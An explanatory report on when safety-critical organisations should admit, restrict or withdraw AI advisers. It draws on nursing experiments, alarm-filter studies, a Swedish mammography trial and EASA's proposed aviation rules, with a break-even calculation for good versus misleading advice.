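# Restricting and withdrawing AI advisers in safety-critical operations

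## What an AI adviser does, and three decisions about it

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a person information, warnings, rankings, predictions or recommendations and leaves that person to decide and act. Most AI advisers have learned their behaviour from past data. Hospitals use them widely, and airlines, air traffic services, power grids and process plants are using or developing them, in work where a mistake can kill. An organisation that does such work must decide whether to use an AI adviser at all, what limits to set on its advice, and when to remove it completely.

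The most familiar example is the deterioration tool used on hospital wards. A nurse often has many patients and can miss the early signs that one of them is getting worse. The tool computes a risk score for each patient from the vital signs, laboratory results and nursing records in their electronic file. Hundreds of hospitals use one such tool, Epic Systems' Deterioration Index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Deterioration alerts are numerous, whether or not AI generates them. A Brisbane hospital with more than 1,000 beds had about 150,000 in 2019, or some 400 a day, according to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*.

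AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by researchers who test AI tools together with the people who use them, describes an imagined night shift on an understaffed surgical wing. Alarms have gone off all night, most of them for nothing. The dashboard tags one patient "low risk", and the nurse moves on to the others. Minutes later that patient's oxygen level plunges. The algorithm had missed a heart rate that had been climbing slowly for hours. The nurse manages to stabilise the patient.

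The system in this scene was an adviser because it supplied a prediction, and a person decided and acted. The nurse could read the chart or walk to the bed at any time. But the tag influenced where the nurse looked, and on a busy night that determined most of what happened next.

### What makes an operation safety-critical

An operation is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. The harm is often irreversible, and there is often little time to prevent it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a "last time to decide" for each decision on a power grid, which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. After an overload alarm, the operator has to start early enough to reduce the load before the hot line expands and disconnects automatically.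 Correct advice that arrives after the last time to decide is useless, and an operator who spends too long working out whether to believe the advice can also act too late.

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a component is a "safety component" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, adds that a system intended solely for user assistance has no safety function. The provider determines the intended purpose, so some advisory tools may fall outside the category because of how their providers describe them, even though a wrong score harms a patient just as much under any description. Because the law classifies products, an organisation deciding about advice has to look at the operation in which it is used, whatever the product's legal class.

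### Advice, alarms and control

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. An automatic controller held the pressure in the methanol tank by adjusting the inflow of nitrogen. If the pressure fell too low, an alarm went off. One group of 23 participants also had an AI decision-support system. The controller acted on the plant, the alarm signalled that a limit had been crossed, and the AI system helped participants work out what to do. In one scenario the controller failed, and participants had to set the nitrogen valve by hand.

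In the standard definition, as explained in *Alarm Management*, a guide by the safety consultancy exida, an industrial alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction or abnormal condition needing a timely response. A limit that only starts a control action or creates a log entry is not an alarm. The simplest type in the IEC's international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the "absolute alarm", which goes off when a measurement passes its setpoint, so anyone who knows the setpoint knows in advance what reading will set it off.

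The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which British hospitals introduced in 2012, is similar to a fixed-threshold alarm. Staff add up points for abnormal vital signs, and a total of five is a clinically significant warning. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* cites a study of the current version in which the five-point threshold had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 86% for cardiac arrest, unplanned critical care or death within 24 hours. Staff had to evaluate 8.2 patients for each true case. But a nurse who doubts the total can redo the sum and see which vital sign produced it, which is seldom possible with a learned score.

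The boundary between advice and control depends on who carries out the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. An adviser may do any of the first three, but a machine that also carries out the decision is in control. Aviation regulators use levels of AI based on a similar idea. The same software can advise or control. Mussi and colleagues describe a planned system that would predict when air traffic supervisors need to split or merge sectors of airspace, and could either recommend the new layout or put it into effect automatically. The organisation chooses which, and only recommending is an advisory role.

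### Why filtering and ranking count as advice

A system that hides some alarms or sorts patients into an order also gives advice, though it may seem more modest than one that recommends a treatment, because it determines what a person does not see. A nurse can disagree with a recommendation on a screen, but not with the hiding of an alarm they don't know about.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) uses 5,037 recorded intensive-care alarms to study an AI filter. The alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Experts had judged 71% of them false, so the case for a filter is strong. The filter keeps each alarm, suppresses it, or defers it for review, and the user sets a limit on the share of suppressed alarms that may be genuine. With the limit at 5%, the filter suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms in the main test and 1.5% of the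 genuine ones, or about two in 137.

In a larger set of runs, the 5% limit silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms. A 10% limit silenced 690, or 16%, because the looser filter suppressed many more alarms overall. A manager who read "10%" as the share of real emergencies that staff would miss would therefore underestimate it. These results come from recordings, and no hospital has connected the filter to its monitors.

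AI Frontiers describes a similar imagined case in a nuclear control room, where an AI filter classes a gradual fall in coolant pressure as benign and the engineer learns of it only when other systems begin to fail. Engineers who prune an alarm list by hand can also hide a real problem, but they leave a list that the operator can read.

### Admission, restriction and withdrawal

*Admission* is the decision to let an AI system advise on an operation. A hospital admits a tool that predicts patient deterioration when the tool's scores first reach someone caring for patients, not when the hospital buys the tool or tests it on old records.

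*Restriction* means limiting what, when or how the AI advises while keeping it in use. The hospital might show the score only for adults, or only after the nurse has entered an assessment of the patient.

*Withdrawal* means removing all of an AI system's advice from an operation, temporarily or permanently. If the hospital takes the score off the screen but the software still sorts the patient list by it, the system is only restricted, because the order of the list is advice. If the software keeps running but nobody on the ward receives anything that depends on its output, the hospital has withdrawn it. A *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that calls for withdrawal, such as a given number of missed emergencies in a month. *Return to service* is the decision to let a withdrawn AI advise again, together with the conditions for doing so.

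The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently from this report. In the Act, it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A hospital switching off its own tool is closer to a recall.

Withdrawing a system is more than the strictest form of restriction, because it also removes uses that people have found for the system without anyone planning them. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a 2021 review of interview studies on early warning scores, found that nurses treated the score as a "licence to escalate", a reason to call for help across ranks and professions. One junior nurse described using it to get round a doctor who was not doing what the patient needed. Scores also help a nurse explain a case by phone at night to a doctor the nurse has never met. A later review, *Impact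 of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, also lists team communication among the things that AI deterioration scores support.

These uses may not appear in the tool's instructions, so a planner who works from the instructions will not replace them. The EU AI Act has a category for uses outside the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but "misuse" is a harsh term for getting a slow doctor to a bedside. A restriction usually leaves such habits partly intact, because staff can still quote a number for most patients, whereas withdrawal ends them all on the same day. The interviews establish that the habits exist but do not measure how much harm losing them would do.

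Withdrawing the AI also leaves people with a job that it has already changed. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing parts of it. In AI Frontiers' control room, management had cut the staff sharply once the AI was in place, and switching it off would not bring those people back. People may also lose the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it, which is called *skill erosion*. For example, a nurse who has worked from a ranked list for three years may be slow to pick out the sickest patient without one.

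### Terms for judging an adviser

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a nurse might leave a grey, sweating patient because the tag reads "low risk". People can also rely too heavily on tools that don't use AI. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 nurses in a British hospital and identified junior nurses' over-reliance on NEWS, an early-warning score, as a risk. The evidence a nurse sets aside may be sound. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses rate their worry about each patient over 31,159 patient-shifts and found that it predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Nurses have information that a model built on the electronic record may lack.

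*Joint performance* is how well people and the AI perform together. A tool with a good record of its own can still make a ward perform worse if nurses follow its errors on patients they would have judged correctly without it, as happened in an experiment with nurses and nursing students.

An AI's *declared operating domain* is the set of stated conditions in which it has been shown to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". For a deterioration score tested on adults in general wards, a maternity ward is outside the domain.

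*Distribution shift* is a change that makes live data differ from the data developers used to build and test the AI. Mussi and colleagues point to rising demand on energy and transport networks. A load forecaster trained before electric cars were common, for example, would have to predict evening peaks unlike any in its training data. The operation can leave the declared domain in this way even if the software hasn't changed.

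*Extreme conditions* are rare or fast-changing situations in which an error may be catastrophic and irreversible, such as a storm that brings down several power lines within minutes. They often fall outside the declared operating domain.

The *fallback* is the people, tools and procedures that do the work when the AI is absent. On a ward, it could be nurses adding up NEWS by hand, and performance may drop less than managers expect. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS outperformed two of the three AI scores, including Epic's, but the third, eCART, outperformed NEWS. At the high-risk threshold, eCART gave a median of eleven hours' warning, NEWS eight hours and Epic's index one hour. The loss from falling back on NEWS therefore depends heavily on which product the hospital is giving up. The study compared only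 the scores, and results could differ for staff and score together.

### What older automation can teach

Much of what investigators know about machine advice under pressure comes from cockpit warnings, autopilot displays and plant alarms that learned nothing from data. According to the IEC's standard, investigation reports on major process incidents have often cited ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance that led to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They listed workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

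These cases are relevant to AI advisers because the people in them, like the nurse with the dashboard, had a machine's output, other evidence that might contradict it, and little time. The lessons from these accidents about attention, trust and workload should apply reasonably well to people who use AI advisers.

Their lessons about the machines apply much less to AI advisers. An engineer can usually trace a conventional warning system's failure to a broken sensor or a badly chosen setpoint, describe it in a manual and train crews to expect it. A learned system has no list of rules to inspect, and its errors may occur where people do not look for them. In AI Frontiers' tests, the algorithm struggled with cases that unaided nurses handled easily.

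An ordinary classifier also gives no sign that its evidence is too poor to use, as Syed and Yasaei point out. They trained a separate reliability score to provide that sign. The score responded to degraded signals, but making suppression depend on it did not improve the results they could guarantee, even on degraded recordings. If people find it hard to catch a machine's regular faults, they will probably find it harder to catch irregular ones, so the older accidents may understate the problem. A hospital also cannot learn from those accidents how often a particular model will be wrong, or on which patients. It has to test the model itself, with its own staff using it, to find out.

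## Whether the AI should advise at all

The usual argument for allowing an AI adviser is that the AI is accurate and a person can reject its advice when it is bad. On this view, adding the AI cannot make matters worse, and it will sometimes catch what the person would have missed. A hospital manager might say that the nurse is still in charge and loses nothing by having one more number on the screen.

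The conclusion would follow if people rejected bad advice, kept good advice, and spent no time telling them apart. Being free to reject advice is not enough. A nurse who may ignore any "low risk" tag still has to know which tags to ignore, and a nurse who already knew how each patient was doing would not need the tags. Developers can check an AI's accuracy on old records, but they can only find out whether people reject its bad advice by giving them bad advice and watching what they do.

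Regulation relies on the same premise. AI Frontiers points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for human oversight, but neither addresses how an AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it.

### What misleading advice did to nurses' judgement

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, the Ohio State University engineers who wrote the AI Frontiers article, ran an experiment on this question with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Most of the students were undergraduates, and they enrolled through a course activity, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

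Each participant monitored patients remotely and worked through ten historical intensive-care cases. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it, in four conditions:

- no AI help;
- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition;
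- the prediction and the annotations together.

Participants then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Participants told emergency patients from the rest 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that they no longer told the two groups apart, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. For example, if unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 60% improvement would widen the gap from 3 points to 4.8, and a 108% loss would make it slightly negative.

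Adding annotations to predictions made no significant difference, although the annotations could have helped participants to catch a bad prediction, because the highlighted data did not always support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations alone moved people's judgement in the same way as predictions, but less.

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case, but the nurses did not reliably make up for the algorithm's mistakes. Participants who saw a misleading prediction got even easy cases wrong. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or to a conscious decision to let the AI decide. If they are right, telling staff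 to stay alert will not help much, because staff do not notice that they are deferring.

The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would cope. However, the analysis took clinical experience into account, and AI Frontiers says that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Participants rated their concern but did not have to act on it, and they could not walk to a bed or ask a colleague. A real ward offers more ways to catch an error, but also more interruptions. The experiment refutes the claim that adding an accurate AI cannot make matters worse, but it does not show how often a working ward would be worse off.

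### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo define it in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as evaluating the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge to them increases. A tester needs cases of rising difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The tester then plots how well they did against how hard the cases were.

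Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method to industry, calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs and uses "brittleness" to mean a collapse of performance in critical scenarios. Two tools can have the same average score even if, as cases get harder, performance declines gradually with one and collapses with the other. In a safety-critical operation, the organisation most needs to know about that collapse, which an average score does not show.

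Morey and Rayo also want the curve to help testers anticipate scenarios they did not try. This is the method's most ambitious aim and the one that most needs checking by other laboratories. A steep decline is a good reason to expect trouble in harder cases, but a gentle decline is weaker evidence of safety, because extreme conditions may differ from the test cases in kind as well as in difficulty.

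AI Frontiers gives three rules for testing before deployment. Testers should test the AI together with people, and look separately at the cases where it excels, struggles and fails. They should also not rely on patching the faults they find, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. A vendor's promise to fix the errors found in a trial is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to admit the AI. Whether the staff noticed the errors and recovered from them matters more.

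The method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data and requires expertise to plan, but it has influenced real decisions. According to AI Frontiers, every tool the group tested had performed impressively in isolation, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy it, and the joint tests helped them decide whether to accept the tool, reject it or invest further.

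### How often the advice must be good

A simple calculation shows how accuracy and human reactions combine. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is good, *G* the average gain in judgement when it is good, and *L* the average loss when it is bad. Compared with working unaided, the average change is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The AI helps on balance when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than the break-even share of good advice, *p\** = *L*/(*G* + *L*).

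The midpoints of the nursing results, *G* = 60 and *L* = 108, give 108/168, or about 64%. The most favourable ends of the two ranges give 59% and the least favourable 69%. So an AI that gave good advice 60% of the time would probably leave these participants worse off, even if a missed emergency mattered no more than one caught early.

In most safety-critical work, harms matter more than equal gains. If a harm counts *w* times as much as an equal gain, the break-even share becomes *wL*/(*G* + *wL*).

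| Weight of a harm against an equal gain | Share of advice that must be good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 97% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the study's percentages describe cases where the AI's predictions were most accurate or most misleading, and much real advice falls between the two. The break-even share would stay the same if typical gains and losses were both smaller by the same proportion, but it would be lower if people ignored mildly bad advice and still benefited from mildly good advice.

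An organisation can also easily use the wrong value for *p*. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. A tool that misses ten of them and raises 20 false alarms classifies 970 patients correctly, or 97%, which exceeds almost every figure in the table. But it is right for only half of the patients who deteriorate, well below even the 64%. An organisation should therefore do the calculation separately for emergencies and for everyone else. It should also measure *p* on its own patients, since a developer's figure may not hold elsewhere, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

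Reducing *L* can help as much as raising *p*. If a better display or better training halved the loss from misleading advice, from 108 to 54, the unweighted break-even share would fall from 64% to 47%. In some experiments, researchers try to reduce *L* by restricting advice to selected cases.

### Where AI advice has helped

A large randomised trial makes this sum unnecessary, because its results already include every case in which the AI helped or misled someone. The best example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images,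 and the AI marked suspicious findings for them.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. It did not cause more false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

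That is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer later diagnoses to 18% more, so chance could explain it. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the AI group would do no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. ecancer, a cancer news service, reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial does not establish this. The evidence for a higher detection rate is stronger. The trial has not shown how many deaths, if any, the AI prevents.

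The trial's conditions were easier than those on a hospital ward at night, because a mammogram does not change while the radiologist looks at it and nobody has to act within minutes. Two people read each image that the AI scored as high risk, but only one radiologist read each low-scoring image, so cancers with low scores were the greatest risk. The overall results include those cases and were still better with the AI. Since the AI both determined how many people read each image and marked the images, the result applies to the whole arrangement, and a clinic that bought only the marking software could not count on it.

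Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, is impressive in a different way. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the study's system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. It uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient, order tests, and revise its working diagnosis as results arrive.

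According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, without the specialist teams that a hospital could call on for its hardest cases, and the simulation did not measure patient outcomes.

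The study is strong evidence that the AI is accurate. However, it compares AI with doctors and does not test doctors *using* AI, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would recognise the 17% of difficult cases that the system got wrong. This could be hard for a doctor who solves about a third of the difficult cases when working alone. The next study may not settle the question either, because, according to EconoTimes, patients at a Boston hospital will interact with the system while researchers compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones.

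The gains and losses in the break-even table came from nursing students rating their concern for patients, and doctors making a diagnosis might react quite differently to good and bad advice. Comparing the 83% with the table therefore doesn't show that the system passes at equal weights and fails when harms count five times as much.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people and AI together in many other tasks, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

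People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the figures. If it is right, the people who most need the AI may be the least able to tell when its advice is wrong.

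Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people made only small checks of their work.

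For an organisation deciding whether to use an AI adviser, the relevant comparison is usually with people working alone, because the alternative is to continue without AI. On that comparison, the research on average favours using the adviser. The comparison with AI alone matters to an organisation that could hand the whole task to the AI, which is a decision about control.

But the average poorly predicts how any particular tool will perform. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, and many participants were crowdworkers or students. The 2026 update also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about the risk scores that hospital wards use. And people can do better on average with AI than alone but still do disastrously worse in a few cases, as the nursing experiment shows.

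People can also rely on AI advice too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance helped some radiologists and harmed others unpredictably. A hospital may therefore gain nothing from an accurate tool, even if nobody follows its errors.

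Evidence of this kind is scarcest where hospitals might soon want it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of systems that can plan and carry out their own steps, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

### Refusing opaque systems

In December 2025 the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They consider "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control, in maintenance and in other safety systems. They say even a transparent system should only offer the pilot options, along with how it selected them and how confident it is in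 each.

One reason they give is consistency with other aircraft systems. Regulators must be able to certify an AI to the same standard, and investigators must be able to find out why it failed. Another is that pilots can only trust a system to the right degree if they understand its limits. Outside its declared operating domain, an AI may stop answering or make up an answer without telling the crew. The associations also argue that people who remain accountable for a decision need a matching degree of understanding and control. They also represent pilots as employees, and the same paper asks that pilots be compensated for the use of their data, but the safety arguments do not depend on that.

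The pilots treat opacity as grounds for refusal, but EASA treats it as a hazard to manage. Its proposed rules, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them, would allow learned systems but at first limit how critical their functions could be. The rules would also forbid these systems to keep learning while in service and require explanations that let operators understand the systems' limits.

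The experiments only partly support the idea that transparency protects the user. The nurses followed the red bar even though they could see annotations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, although their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But the pilots also want transparency for certification and accident investigation, and none of these experiments tested its value for those purposes.

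The break-even formula also helps explain why pilots might reasonably be stricter than radiologists. Two trained pilots with reliable instruments already handle most flights well, so even good advice adds little. If *G* were only 6 and *L* stayed at 108, 95% of the advice would have to be good to break even, even with gains and losses weighted equally. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any operation that is already very safe.

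A rule against all opaque systems is weak because it excludes them regardless of their results. Applied strictly in medicine, it would probably have kept out the Swedish mammography AI and the higher detection rate that came with it.

### The cost of saying no

Refusing an AI can also lead to deaths. If the Swedish detection rates held elsewhere, screening with AI would find about 67 more cancers than standard screening among every 1,000 women with breast cancer. A health service that refused the AI would never learn which women had those missed cancers. The records would list them as ordinary interval cancers, and nobody would investigate the decision to refuse the AI. Harm from an AI that misleads a doctor is much easier to trace, so managers who want to avoid blame have a reason to refuse it even when using it would do more good.

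Staff shortages strengthen the argument for using AI. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, and according to the trial report, the results could justify adopting AI, particularly where there are too few health professionals. A new tool should be compared with the care patients get now, which may come from a tired nurse with too many patients, rather than with an attentive expert at every bedside. But if management uses the AI as a reason to cut staff further, that comparison no longer holds, because the people who were supposed to catch the AI's mistakes are gone.

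This argument depends on evidence that people do better with the tool. That evidence exists for mammography but not yet for Microsoft's system, despite the large gap between its score and the doctors'. Those who stress the harm of refusing the tool and those who insist on joint tests should therefore agree about the mammography AI. They disagree about what to do when nobody has tested people and the tool together. Morey, arguing for testing first, said, "An AI algorithm can never be perfect." The people and the AI together therefore have to be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly. Those who stress the harm of refusal reply that joint tests take time, that patients come to harm in the meantime, and that the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in.

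Where an error can kill within minutes, the arguments favour testing an AI adviser before using it. The nursing experiment shows that an AI can lead users who would have judged well to judge badly without noticing, and a hospital cannot detect this risk from accuracy figures. The delay need not be long. A hospital can first run the software on live data without showing anyone the output, to measure how often the advice would have been good. It can then give its own nurses simulated cases that include some deliberately bad advice, to see how they react. If both results are encouraging, it can introduce the tool on randomly chosen wards and compare patient outcomes with those on the other wards.

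Operators should demand more evidence for an AI adviser when people already manage well without it. A screening service that cannot find a second radiologist has more to gain from an imperfect adviser than a crew of two alert pilots, so it can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

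## Limiting the subjects on which the AI advises

An organisation that uses an AI adviser must decide which questions the AI may help to answer. A hospital may want a deterioration score for adults on general wards but not for newborns. A refinery may want warnings about failing pumps but no suggestions about when to shut the plant down. These subject limits apply in routine operations as well as in emergencies.

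### Ways to draw the line

An organisation can limit an AI by task, letting it only gather information, or also analyse it, or also recommend an action. A grid operator could let an AI list the power lines that are close to overload and let engineers choose the remedy. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting relevant data influenced people's judgement less than a prediction did, so limiting an AI by task probably reduces both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

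Limits based on population or equipment follow the evidence more closely. An AI's good results on adults do not show that its scores are reliable for children, and a model trained on one make of pump may fail on another. These limits are also the easiest to write down, because age and pump type are usually on record.

Severity and reversibility are harder criteria to apply. Mussi and colleagues list what engineers can do about an overloaded line: reconnect parts of the grid, move generation elsewhere, limit consumption or draw on batteries. An operator might accept AI advice about using batteries, which engineers can reverse within minutes, but not about cutting off customers. But a rule against advice on decisions with severe consequences would exclude the subjects where the AI could save the most lives.

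It makes sense to base the limits on how much harm could result from following wrong advice. If a system wrongly warns pilots that a runway is too short, they make another approach, but if it wrongly tells them that the runway is long enough, people may die. An organisation could therefore let an AI raise concerns but never give reassurance. This works less well over time if staff start to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

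The last way is to ask whether someone independently checks the output. Grid engineers already test their own solutions in a simulator before acting, and they could test an AI's suggestions the same way. A bad suggestion would then waste their time, which is harmless as long as they finish before they have to decide. But a nurse who reads a chart after seeing a "low risk" tag has not checked independently, because the tag may have influenced what the nurse looks for.

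### Aviation: levels of AI and a declared domain

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI that differ in how the work is divided between the AI and the person.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Advisory role? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | No |
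| 1: augmentation and assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Yes |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | No, it has some control |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | No, it has control |

Level 1 covers almost everything that this report calls advice, from a tidier display to a recommended diversion. It is divided into general assistance (1A) and help with decisions (1B), according to Halldale. Under EASA's proposed rules, a system's authority determines its class, and its effect on safety also influences how much evidence the developer must provide. The European Cockpit Association objects to any rule that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would rule out Level 2 in such work.

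The levels therefore limit the AI's role but not the subjects on which it advises. The declared operating domain limits those. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants which task the system supports, which decisions it may influence and where its domain ends. It also suggests asking, "What should the system not be used for?" This helps because a description of where a system works can leave users unsure about cases just outside it.

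EASA gave developers no further guidance on defining the domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a preprint from November 2025, proposes a method. It treats the domain of the whole system separately from that of its learned component. The two can differ, for example when an airline uses a landing aid day and night but its developers trained the camera model inside it only on daylight images.

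Runway overrun alerting is an example of a very narrow subject, since these systems address only whether the aircraft can stop on the runway available. They may be the first AI applications that EASA certifies, with traffic detection next, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié*, reports that EASA approved Embraer's runway overrun alerting system for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026. The article mentions algorithms but not AI. During the final approach, the system keeps recalculating whether the aircraft can stop on the runway, using its speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability and the state of the runway. If the runway looks too short, the system alerts the crew, but the captain still decides whether to abandon the landing or, once on the ground, brake differently.

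An AI version would suit a regulator for the same reasons. It would have few inputs, and engineers could compare its predictions with where each aircraft stopped.

FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, covers a much wider subject. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is designed to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and that the company insists the pilot decides. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a contest that EASA held in September 2026, but the contest is not a step towards certification. A crew could consult it about a sick passenger, a failed engine, a closed airport or all three at once, and no tester could list every such combination. The pilot decides with both systems, but only the runway system's subject is narrow enough to test thoroughly.

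### When someone checks the output

EASA also proposes a lighter rule for AI tools that approved organisations, such as maintenance companies, use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing it is fit for use. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

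The rule is sensible, but the word "fully" makes it hard to meet. Another finalist in EASA's contest analyses aviation safety reports. Suppose such a tool picks 50 of 1,000 reports for an analyst to read. The analyst can verify those 50, but will miss any serious report among the other 950. Checking the tool fully would mean reading all 1,000, which would leave little point in using it.

The exemption therefore suits tools whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An engineer can look up every regulation that a certification assistant cites, for instance, although this won't reveal any that it left out. The exemption also depends on people continuing to check. After several hundred correct answers, a busy engineer may only glance at the next one, and the organisation is then relying on an unqualified tool.

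### Where EASA's rules stand

None of this was binding in September 2026. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

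The concept paper of 3 June 2026 is guidance for future rules. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper in its current AI plan and took comments on it until 12 August. The paper adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. An airline that wants an AI adviser now can use both documents to plan its limits, but it may have to revise those limits when the final rules arrive.

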